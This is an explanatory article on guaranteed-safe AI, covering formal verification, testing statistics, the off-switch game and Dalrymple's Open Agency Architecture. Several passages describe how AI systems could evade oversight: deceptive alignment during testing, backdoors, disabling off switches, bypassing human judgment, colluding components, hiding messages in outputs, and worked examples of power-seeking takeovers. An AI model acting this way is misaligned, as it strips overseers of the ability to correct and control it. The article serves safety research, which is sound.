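# Guaranteed-safe AI: world models, safety specifications and verifiers

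## What a proof of safety is, and why testing was thought insufficient

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which people use an AI system's outputs only when they come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is mathematical, so it holds relative to a mathematical description of the system's environment and a written statement of the effects that people will accept there. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), gave the family its name. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass exceptionally rigorous certification, and the paper argues that AI systems that could do as much damage should meet standards at least as strict.

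Suppose an AI system has designed the control software for a town's water treatment plant, which sets how far each valve opens and how much chlorine is added from minute to minute. (Water supply is among the critical infrastructure that Dalrymple and colleagues hope to secure in this way.) The world model would be a set of equations for the plant, covering how fast the tanks fill, how quickly chlorine decays, how often pumps fail and how dirty the river can get. The safety specification would state the operators' requirements in the same mathematical terms, for example that the chance of chlorine at the outlet leaving a set range is at most one in 100,000 per year. The verifier would try to show that the controller meets the specification wherever the equations hold. If it could not, the controller would not be put into service.

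### Proofs, certificates and checkers

The controller is an example of a policy, a rule that maps what a system has observed and done so far to its next action. A policy can be as simple as a thermostat's one-line rule or as complex as a large neural network with billions of numbers. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or policy satisfies a precise statement in every case the statement covers.

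A single tank is enough to show how this works. Say the tank overflows at 10 metres, and inflow raises the level by anything from 0 to 1 metre a minute. The policy goes by the level at the start of each minute. Above 8 metres it opens a drain that removes 2 metres over the minute; otherwise it keeps the drain shut. The tank starts at or below 9 metres. A tester could simulate a million patterns of inflow without seeing an overflow, and infinitely many patterns would remain untried. A proof covers all of them:

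- If the level is 8 metres or less, the drain is shut, and a minute later the level is at most 8 + 1 = 9.
- If the level is between 8 and 9 metres, the drain is open, and a minute later the level is at most 9 − 2 + 1 = 8.

If the level in the tank starts a minute at or below 9 metres, it therefore ends the minute at or below 9 metres, and it never reaches 10 metres, however long the plant runs.

A proof certificate is a record of such an argument, complete enough that others can check it without trusting whoever produced it. Here the certificate would consist of the number 9 and the two inequalities. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a certificate only if every step is valid. If the certificate gave 8.5 metres as the ceiling, the checker would reject it, because a tank at 8 metres can rise to 9.

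Someone had to find the number 9, but checking it took only two sums. This difference in effort grows with the size of the system. A search for a proof about a real controller may have to try an enormous number of candidate arguments, most of which fail, whereas the checker goes through one finished argument once. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to finding a needle in a haystack versus confirming that it is a needle, and they say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

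Much of the proposal rests on this asymmetry. People could let a powerful AI system that they neither understand nor trust search for the controller and its proof, because the checker would reject a mistaken or dishonest proof. They would still have to trust the checker, which is short enough to read, and the world model and specification, which the checker takes as given. If a storm fills the tank at 3 metres a minute, the tank overflows even though the proof remains valid. Proving even fairly simple properties of software has also required highly specialised labour. The 2024 paper acknowledges this and expresses the hope that AI systems will take over most of that work.

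### Probability and Knightian uncertainty

Few facts about a water plant are as definite as a maximum inflow. Some events can be given good probabilities. If pumps of one make have failed on one day in a thousand over many years, the world model can use a daily failure probability of 0.001. For other events, such as the new factory upstream spilling solvent into the river this year, nobody can justify a single number. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle it alongside ordinary probability.

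One way to represent it is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, all treated as possible. Suppose the engineers can say only that the chance of a spill in a given year lies somewhere between 1% and 20%. Suppose also that the controller lets bad water through with probability 0.001 in a year without a spill and 0.02 in a year with one. If q is the chance of a spill, the overall risk is

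0.001 × (1 − q) + 0.02 × q,

which runs from about 0.0012 when q is 1% to 0.0048 when q is 20%. A guarantee over the whole set has to hold for its worst member, so the engineers can promise a risk of no more than 0.0048 a year. Had they settled on a single guess of 5% for the spill, they would have calculated 0.00195 and announced that the plant met a limit of 0.002. The price of the more cautious method is that a very wide set can leave a perfectly useful controller with no guarantee worth having.

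### What a run of successes shows

The obvious alternative to a proof is to try the controller out and count the failures. How much does a clean record establish? Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives the standard answer with a short derivation. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

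(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. About 3,000 clean trials thus support a failure rate below one in a thousand. The rule bounds the failure rate, and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) warns against reading the 3 as a ceiling on the number of future failures.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser version. They write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate in the same conditions is "probably" below one in a million miles. If each mile is treated as a trial, a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete the million without a failure with probability (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37% (1/e), so the claim holds at only about 63% confidence. At the customary 95%,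 a million miles without a failure support a rate below three per million, and a rate below one per million takes three million miles. An observer who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would also end up about 63% sure, so "probably" is defensible in the sense of "more likely than not", but that is a weak basis for certification.

The lower the tolerable failure rate, the more testing it takes to show that a system meets it. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises RAND Corporation research which found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same figure. *Driving to Safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, estimates that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would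 generally take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets tens and sometimes hundreds of years. It concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety.

Aviation is stricter still. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, which excludes software faults. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) later funded a programme on these ideas to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. If that means failure rates this low, trial runs will not be enough to demonstrate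 them.

### When the trials do not resemble the use

This arithmetic holds only if the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet later. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. The million safe miles would then come from traffic conditions that no longer exist. A water controller that ran well through one wet year has the same problem in a drought. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of powerful AI should assume such shifts will occur, since using the AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

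Testing is even less reliable against adversaries, because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose one input in ten million makes a system misbehave. A million random tests will miss every such input about nine times in ten. The testers will then be right to report a low failure rate, but an attacker who finds one bad input can send it every time. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation before its release, and users got round its precautions within a day. The 2024 paper also mentions a worse case, in which someone plants a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

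A system may also behave differently when people test it. In *deceptive alignment*, an AI system picks up on features unique to the test environment and behaves well there in order to subvert the evaluation. Such a system can pass every test and still fail at any rate in use, and running more tests does not help. Dalrymple and colleagues say that tests have trouble ruling this out. They do not estimate how common it is, so the possibility is a reason to doubt clean results from capable systems, but it does not show that any particular result is false.

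### Bridges and fault trees

Older branches of engineering ran into the limits of testing long ago, and the 2024 paper's main historical comparison is with bridge-building. By its figures, about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

*Bridge Disasters in America*, written in 1887 by the American engineer Vose, supports the point about tests. About forty bridges a year were then falling in the United States. Vose wrote that a bridge's survival under a heavy load "means absolutely nothing", since every defective bridge that ever fell had passed that test. One company loaded a new highway bridge, saw it stand, and handed it over to satisfied county commissioners. Within ten years it broke under a single team and a little snow, which together weighed no more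 than half the test load. Vose thought "five minutes of honest arithmetic" would have condemned the bridge the day it was finished.

Vose gives less support to the idea that engineers lacked theory. He thought they already knew how to calculate a safe bridge, and he blamed dishonest builders, ignorant officials, bad iron and worthless inspection. He also warned that a bridge can satisfy the calculations and still be a bad one. After the collapse at Tariffville, tests on the bridge's iron rods put their elastic limit, beyond which iron does not recover its shape, at 19,000 pounds per square inch. The strain on them could reach 22,000 at any time. No ordinary inspection would have found the weakness. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, a calculation that assumed sound iron would have used a wrong world model. The history favours calculation over trial loads, and it equally favours checking that the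 calculation describes the actual bridge.

Calculation can also reduce the amount of testing needed. A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures would cause a whole system to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at a rate of at most 1/n², which is one in a million when n is 1,000. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take three million trials of the pair without a failure. Testing the components separately takes about 3,000 trials each, though the combined confidence is somewhat lower (at least 90%).

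The saving depends on the failures being independent. Suppose a car detects obstacles with a camera and with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and fog can blind both. If the camera fails one time in 1,000, and one in ten of those failures comes with a lidar failure, both fail together one time in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million calculated from the fault tree, and testing each sensor separately, however many times, would not have revealed it.

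Testing is still necessary. Bertolino and Strigini write in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testing finds bugs for developers to remove and helps to evaluate reliability, though only exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults. If one failure in a thousand is tolerable and the trials resemble actual use, 3,000 runs without a failure are good evidence and probably take much less work than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a quantitative case for safety may rest on experiment, theory or both. They say that adversarial tests and randomised simulations yield stronger bounds than plain trials, and they want evaluations that take little work to be developed alongside ambitious proofs. A verifier also depends on measurements. The proof about the tank used the fact that inflow never exceeds 1 metre a minute, which the engineers can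 learn only from gauges at the plant and records of past storms.

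## 2016 to 2022: early proposals for provable and verified AI

Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design to the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961 and which was arguably the first system with separate components for world model, specification and verification. In a logic problem, the user gave the program a starting formula, a target formula and rules for turning one formula into another. The program applied rules that reduced the difference between the current formula and the target, and stopped when the two matched. The rules served as the world model, the target as the specification and the comparison as the verifier.

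A user can write down a logic problem in full because it consists only of formulas and rules, but nobody can describe a street or a household that completely. Stuart Russell, Sanjit Seshia, Christian Szegedy and Jeannette Wing had each worked on some part of this difficulty before they co-wrote the 2024 paper.

### A machine that does not know its objective

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was concerned with the objectives people give machines. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell instead proposed building machines on three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from people's choices.

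Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching them act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts this as a game for two players, a human and a robot. The game consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given both actions, and a reward function that depends on a parameter θ. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the initial probability of each value. At every step, both see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The human "knows" θ only in the sense that she acts as if she did. Russell compares this to telling "cat" from "cut" by ear without being able to write down the rule.

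Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.48, and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. From this the robot could infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it would take the average, 0.25, as its estimate and make 90 staples, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more.

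*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to a robot's off switch. The robot has a plan and can carry it out without asking (for example, by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If the human judges plans correctly, the options compare as follows.

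| Robot's choice | Plan is good (70%) | Plan is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting beats acting by 6, the expected harm that the human prevents (0.3 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human lets a plan go ahead exactly when it benefits her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan might either benefit or harm her.

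The proof requires the human's decision to carry information about the plan. If she decided by coin toss, waiting would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would do better to act. If she instead misjudges good and bad plans alike with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This exceeds 1, the value of acting, until e reaches about 46%, so a robot this unsure should defer to her even if she is a rather poor judge.

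A confident robot should not defer to a human who errs too often. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9(1 − e) − 0.2e, where e is the human's error rate. The robot therefore does better by bypassing anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. If it is completely certain about the human's preferences, it defers only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this reasonable in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not show the child an off switch. But the robot's confidence may be mistaken, and then it loses the incentive to defer just when people need it to.

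Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this problem, since it would then be too unsure of what people want to be of much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask for uncertainty that matches what the robot has grounds to believe. They also point out that in their model the robot learns about the plan only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might gain by disabling the switch, consulting those sources and then deciding for itself.

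The theorem behind "provably beneficial" is about expected reward inside the game. Russell writes that in some cases the human can expect more reward with the robot than without it, whatever her actual reward function is, and that this holds under "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". The guarantee would apply to a real robot only if its program solved the game and people behaved as the game assumes. Solving the game is hard, though *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The robot still needs some account of how people's choices relate to their preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess match, which one player usually loses without meaning to. He thought that robots could probably learn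 from such behaviour only with much better cognitive models of humans.

The 2024 paper treats the cooperative game as one possible source of safety specifications. Designers would require the AI system to be provably beneficial within the game, and the world model would need to include assumptions about human behaviour. Russell first intended a broader role for the game. In his earlier article, he doubted proposals for provably enforceable restrictions on behaviour, and compared devising them to writing loophole-free tax law for superintelligent tax evaders. The 2024 paper, which he co-wrote, devotes considerable space to written restrictions of that kind.

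### Specifying the car instead of its camera

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) wanted people to write requirements down. They started from the way engineers already verify circuits and device drivers. A verification tool takes a model of the system S, a model of its environment E and a property Φ, and reports whether S satisfies Φ in E. The tool typically provides a counterexample, meaning a run of the system that violates Φ, if the answer is no, and sometimes provides a certificate if the answer is yes. In the later vocabulary of guaranteed-safe AI, E is the world model and Φ is the safety specification.

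Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes much the same set-up in *Trustworthy AI* (2020). One example is a proof that a program whose parts run at the same time never reaches a deadlock, where each part is stuck waiting for another. Wing notes that engineers often also specify the environment, which makes explicit the assumptions the proof depends on.

Seshia and colleagues identified five places where AI breaks this routine.

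The first difficulty is modelling the environment. Engineers usually treat what they do not know about it as nondeterminism. The model allows a set of possible behaviours, usually a broad one, and the proof has to hold for all of them. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A broad model then produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. For example, if the model allows any pedestrian to leap in front of any car at any moment, no car can be proved safe.

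The second difficulty is the specification, because it is unclear how to state "recognises humans" formally. The third is modelling the system itself. A C program is known exactly, but a neural network is trained on millions of data points and may keep changing as it learns. Seshia and colleagues already considered thousands of parameters difficult to handle, and large networks now have billions.

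Fourth, the reasoning has to scale. Most verification tools answered yes-or-no questions, but a car mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions among unpredictable people, and some of its requirements are matters of degree. The last challenge is design. Ideally, engineers would make a system correct from the start by choosing training data and network structure to suit the specification. Engineers also lacked a theory for combining learned and conventional parts.

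Seshia and colleagues proposed writing specifications for the whole system, without mentioning its machine learning components. Engineers may not need a formal definition of correct object recognition if they can state precisely what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves.

In a hypothetical example, a car travels at 10 metres a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and takes half a second to react. It must never come within 2 metres of an object while moving. It covers 5 metres before it brakes and 10 while braking, so it has to detect anything standing in the road from at least 17 metres away. A proof that the car meets this rule therefore requires the camera software to report an object by that point, even if it mistakes a parked motorcycle for a postbox. This is a far simpler requirement than recognising objects correctly, but engineers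 would still have to measure how often the camera misses an object at 17 metres.

The 2024 paper adopts this system-level approach. It also takes up a proposal from *Toward verified artificial intelligence*, the article's revised 2022 version, for methods that would automatically work out what each component must contribute. The 17-metre rule is an example of such a requirement, worked out by hand.

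Seshia and colleagues proposed a related way to handle the environment. Engineers would find assumptions about the surroundings that are sufficient to guarantee the property, and the system would check during operation that they still hold. Weaker assumptions would make the guarantee apply more widely, but engineers might have to accept stronger ones that the system can check quickly and explain to a human operator. The car above could check its own speed and test whether the road is dry enough for the assumed braking. In early work, Seshia and colleagues showed that designers could extract such assumptions in simple cases. The 2024 paper calls for the same kind of runtime monitor, and adds that a backup controller should take over when an assumption fails, because shutting down the controller of a moving car is not safe.

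### A translator and a prover that train each other

All of this still requires the labour of writing formal statements and proving them. Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed giving much of that work to machines in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The paper describes autoformalisation as a system that learns to read ordinary mathematical text and turn it into machine-checkable statements and proofs, with as little human help as possible. Szegedy argued that this was a promising way for machines to learn general reasoning across mathematics and computer science.

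The difficulty is to find training data, because few people have translated mathematics into formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues, in their account of Szegedy's approach, start the prover on existing libraries of formal theorems. The translator starts on a small stock of human-checked translations and on cycle-consistency training, which rewards it when a text translated into formal language and back again comes out unchanged. The two then improve together:

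1. The translator reads a theorem in a textbook and writes a formal version.
2. The prover searches for a proof of that version, and may use the textbook's own proof as a sketch.
3. A proof checker accepts or rejects what the prover finds.
4. If the formal version has a valid proof and is useful for proving other statements, as the textbook theorem is, it counts as a correct translation and the translator trains on it.
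5. The prover trains on its successful proofs, and the next round begins.

A textbook might state that the sum of two odd numbers is even. If the translator writes that the sum is odd, the prover finds no proof and the translation is rejected. If it writes only that the sum is a whole number, the prover succeeds because the statement is true, even though the translation is bad. Only the test of usefulness can catch this error, because the whole-number version does not help prove the textbook's later result that the sum of four odd numbers is even.

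Translation errors are a bigger problem for safety specifications than for textbooks. Suppose the translator turns "the tank never overflows" into "the level never falls below zero". The second statement is easy to prove, and the checker correctly accepts the proof, but it doesn't show that the tank never overflows. In a textbook, later theorems that depend on a mistranslated one can expose the error. An operator's requirement usually has no later results that depend on it, so someone who understands both the plant and the formal language still has to read the translation.

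Automatic translation of mathematics into formal language progressed quickly. In 2022 *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, by Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues, reported that language models translated 25.3% of a set of mathematical competition problems perfectly, which the researchers found surprising. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2026), automatic systems had completed a formalisation project on the prime number theorem by the end of 2025. But the first of the four challenges listed in the slides is still whether the formal version matches the original.

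Dalrymple and colleagues see Szegedy's loop as a way to build an expert prover without building a dangerous agent. The prover would train only on mathematics and computer science, and its only action would be to add proven facts to a library, so it would learn little about the outside world and could not directly affect it. It could work on the water controller without any training on rivers, provided that people had already described the river in equations.

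## 2022 and 2023: the Open Agency Architecture

Szegedy's prover would never act on the outside world, so it could not build or run a factory. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, looked for a way to give AI systems such work without handing all of it to a single agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* had treated advanced AI as a range of services that perform tasks, whereas most studies imagined one mind pursuing goals. In *The Open Agency Model*, he describes how people could organise such services.

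A unitary agent, in Drexler's terms, has its own goals, makes its own plans (perhaps in a form nobody can read) and carries them out. An open agency gives these jobs to different components. To build a factory, people would describe what they want to several generative models, which would produce competing plans. Other models would criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Task-specific systems would then carry it out in small steps, on a fixed budget and schedule, while independent monitors reported on progress. Drexler has no objection to a single agent playing a board game or driving a car. He also points out that the scheme divides up roles, not abilities, so one very capable model could fill several roles.

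The safety of such an agency depends on how good its critics are. A planning model far more capable than the critics might produce a plan whose dangers they all miss, or the models might collude. Drexler argues that deliberate diversity among AI systems makes collusion very hard to sustain. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a broader objection. He expected that either the separate services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain a general intelligence, leaving the whole problem of control unsolved.

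David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad and is the first author of the 2024 paper, responded in December 2022 with *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, posted on the LessWrong forum. The planning component in his proposal may be a general intelligence, but people would use its plans only after a program had proved that the plans met a formal specification. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), a long explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie trace the name and many of the high-level ideas to Drexler.

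### Buying time

In an earlier post, *Threat Model*, Dalrymple asked how to build an AI system that would ethically end the "acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. This is the period in which somebody might build an AI system that causes an irreversible catastrophe, and nothing reliably prevents it. His aim was a tightly limited AI system that would help to end this period, rather than one that people could trust forever. People would then have time for the harder problem of building AI that shares human values. Dalrymple said he would prefer AI systems that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but feared that nobody would work out how to build them soon enough.

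In August 2023 Dalrymple published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which proposes a modest specification covering the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Meeting it would still be a very ambitious job, because preventing catastrophe might include stopping other people's dangerous AI. When a commenter asked whether the system would have to block every powerful AI system that human experts had not approved, the answer in the thread was yes. Dalrymple acknowledges in the list that such work requires dangerous capabilities and international agreement on how to use them.

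Dalrymple's distrust of autonomous optimisers comes from an assumption in *Threat Model*. Many possible systems usually score equally well in training, and Dalrymple assumes that training will produce whichever of them is worst for humanity's survival, perhaps through bad luck in the random starting values. He adopts this assumption as a precaution, without claiming that it is likely. Under it, a good training score cannot be used to predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, and an agent free to act indefinitely will eventually meet some. The design therefore has to supply guarantees that hold for every system training might produce.

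### Building the world model

First, AI systems called modellers turn scientific papers, measurements and experts' ideas into a formal model of the world. Kolly and Segerie expected the modellers to be language models close to human-level generality, and mentioned a plan to go through two million papers. The world model would have many levels, from quantum chemistry upwards, each with its own laws. It can usually leave out the molecules in an ordinary room, but if a robot is doing a chemistry experiment there, the model has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion.

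Where science does not settle which theory or value is right, the model keeps all the candidates. Dalrymple calls the model "infra-Bayesian", after a theory of learning and decision-making under Knightian uncertainty, but says he mostly means credal sets. A guarantee must hold for every member of the set, as it did for the chance of a solvent spill at the water plant.

Human experts check the result much as programmers review each other's code. Each change is small enough for one specialist to understand, and a version-control system records who approved it and where people disagree. Dalrymple cites Google's several billion lines of code and says that at least three people have reviewed every line. Some modellers would also search for sequences of events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. For instance, if the model let water run uphill through an unpowered pump,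 the experts would know that something was missing.

Such a model would leave out anything the AI systems had learned that people could not understand. Dalrymple accepts this loss for world models but thinks it would be too great for policies. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page, but the best play is beyond any human. He also cites MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, as evidence that separating the world model from the policy need not make a system weak. However, people cannot read MuZero's model, so the example does not show that a model they could understand would be good enough for the job.

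Users of the finished model would have to trust the reviewers' understanding and trust that reality lies close to at least one member of the set. Dalrymple's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is the claim that such a model is achievable.

### Writing down what people want

Stakeholders then discuss their wishes with AI systems called elicitors, which translate those wishes into the formal language of the world model. Dalrymple contrasts this reliance on conversation with Russell's approach, in which the machine infers preferences from behaviour. He thinks conversation is enough because the system needs to know very little about human values to avoid a catastrophe.

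Each resulting requirement assigns a number to a whole course of events, including the AI system's own actions. Values near zero mean that little has gone wrong. According to the 2023 list, scoring only the final state is not enough. If only the outcome counted, a region with clean water would score the same whether or not the system had cut off the neighbouring region to get it.

Most of the requirements are prohibitions. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple compared them to a noise limit, since people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels even if they know nothing about music. He hoped to define many harms as violations of a boundary around each person. The boundary would be a Markov blanket, the set of variables through which a thing and its surroundings influence each other. Violence and pandemics cross this boundary from outside, but cancer develops inside it,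 so telling the system to prevent cancer would also mean telling it to cross the boundary.

In the comments on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Dalrymple wrote that several people have to understand and sign off on the formal text. He was happy for AI assistants to help draft it, and insisted that automated red-teamers search it for holes, meaning events that satisfy every requirement but that people would hate. If the reviewers and red-teamers all miss a hole, later proofs will not reveal it. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is the claim that a manageable list of requirements can make catastrophe very unlikely.

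### Training a policy and checking it

Reinforcement learning then uses the world model and the requirements to train a policy, improving it by trial and error according to a score. Language models suggest starting strategies. A simulator searches the whole set of models for cases where the current policy could fail, and training continues on those cases. Training produces several policies that weigh the requirements differently, and a bargaining rule chooses among them on the stakeholders' behalf.

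Scoring a policy only on its probability of success would encourage it to seek power, because more power nearly always makes success a little more likely. Suppose one plan for supplying water works with probability 98.5%, and another, which also takes over the electricity grid to protect the pumps, works with probability 99.9%. A policy trained to maximise the probability of success would take over the grid. Dalrymple's list caps the score at a reasonable level, such as 98%, so that both plans get the same score. It then subtracts points for any departure from what would have happened without powerful AI, so the plan that leaves the grid alone scores higher.

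The penalty creates a new problem, because a policy could reduce departures by forcing everyone to behave as predicted. Dalrymple proposes leaving human behaviour very open in the world model, and argues that not interfering would then be the most effective way to keep departures small. A commenter asked how he would define a departure, given that everything the system does has knock-on effects. Another reader replied, but the thread contains no definition.

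The chosen policy next goes to a model checker, a program that tries to prove limits on how often the policy breaks the requirements. Dalrymple proposes to use branch-and-bound methods, which calculate a rough limit for a whole range of cases and split the range wherever the limit is too loose. Suppose that dirt in the river uses up between 0 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and that the controller always adds 2 more than the dirt will use. The specification requires at least 1 to remain. A checker that treats the dose and the loss separately would proceed like this:

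- Over the whole range, the smallest dose is 2 and the largest loss is 4, so it can promise only −2.
- With the range split in half, it can promise 0 in each half. For losses between 2 and 4, for example, the smallest dose is 4 and the largest loss is 4.
- With the range split into quarters, it can promise 1 in each quarter, which completes the proof.

Splitting isn't needed to see that 2 milligrams always remain, because the formula is simple, but a neural network has no such formula. An untrusted AI system could suggest where to split, since bad suggestions would only waste time. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. They also report that model checking of policies trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments.

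People still have to trust the checker and the computers that run it. The list calls for proofs about both, with the proof about the checker written by hand in a proof assistant. It also calls for penalising complicated policies, so that a dangerous planner has little room to hide a message or a copy of itself in the output. Finally, stakeholders would read reports comparing the policy's expected effects with the world's current course, and vote on whether to deploy it.

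### Deployment with a deadline

The approved policy makes high-level decisions and delegates the rest to narrow policies, each trained for one short task. Separate components combine sensor readings and estimate the state of the world. Kolly and Segerie suggest that the top-level policy might run for a week at a time and a narrow one for a minute. People could then inspect the results, correct the model or the requirements, and train a replacement. They could also delete a malfunctioning policy, or require several policies to agree before acting, as aircraft do with triple-redundant computers.

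Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had studied when a robot would let a human switch it off. Dalrymple replaces the switch with a timer. The policy's score depends only on what happens up to the deadline, and turns negative if the policy has not shut down gracefully by then. A policy that maximises this score gains nothing by disabling the timer or persuading people to extend it. Training may not produce such a policy, so the model checker has to confirm that the trained policy shuts down.

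A deadline also reduces the incentive to gather power. Suppose a policy scores one point for each hour of useful work, but could spend 100 hours taking over other people's computers and then work twice as fast. In a 168-hour week, it would score 168 points by working steadily and 136 by taking over the computers first. The takeover would pay off only if the policy ran for more than 200 hours. But if the takeover needed just 50 hours, the policy would score 236 points within the week, so the specification still has to rule out quick takeovers.

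Dalrymple's original post suggests a much longer limit, in which the founding coalition might give the top-level policy "some number of decades", depending on how long a fuller solution to alignment would take. Over decades, nearly any seizure of power has time to become worthwhile, so almost all of the protection would have to come from the specification. Kolly and Segerie say that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Even the weekly version works only if the people who decide on renewal are still alive and able to judge for themselves at the end of each period.

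### Objections and Dalrymple's replies

Many readers doubted that anyone could build the world model. In the comments on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a reader with years of experience in quantum chemistry wrote that scientists cannot reliably use simulations to predict whether a material will be a superconductor. Simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across takes days on hundreds of processor cores. Another reader thought the project would need closer to 60 years than six.

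Dalrymple agreed that it would be among humanity's largest scientific projects, but according to Kolly and Segerie he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. He argued that the modellers would mostly consolidate known science, and that the inventive work would be in engineering. The model can also be coarse, as long as it allows for a wide range of behaviour wherever it cannot predict the outcome, such as with a new material. The checker will then reject plans that depend on the details. This answers the chemist's point about safety but not about usefulness, because a system limited to well-understood materials may be unable to do the job it was built for. A later reviewer of the Kolly and Segerie post doubted that the method could produce even a provably safe robot factory.

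Critics doubted both the training and the checking. Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that had used infra-Bayesian uncertainty, and could not tell whether anyone could train a policy in one. They noted that MuZero does badly at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The design addresses this by having language models supply the initial strategies, but Kolly and Segerie found it unclear how to combine the two. A commenter on the 2023 list argued that the world has too many possible states and actions for model checking, so any practical checker would have to skip cases or simplify them badly. Dalrymple replied that a checker can calculate valid limits even for a model with infinitely many states, by grouping the states and allowing for the worst case in each group. He conceded that the limits might be too loose to justify using the policy, in which case it would never leave the box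 and the result would be "a flop rather than a foom" (a runaway AI). He did not expect existing methods to scale well without powerful AI to guide them. He thought the hardest part was finding a mathematical language that could join many scientific models.

In the original post, he made a similar claim about the whole plan, saying that people would find out before deployment if any of its main hypotheses failed. This is convincing for model checking, where failure means that no proof is found. It is less convincing for the world model and the requirements, because a danger that every reviewer overlooks would not prevent a proof.

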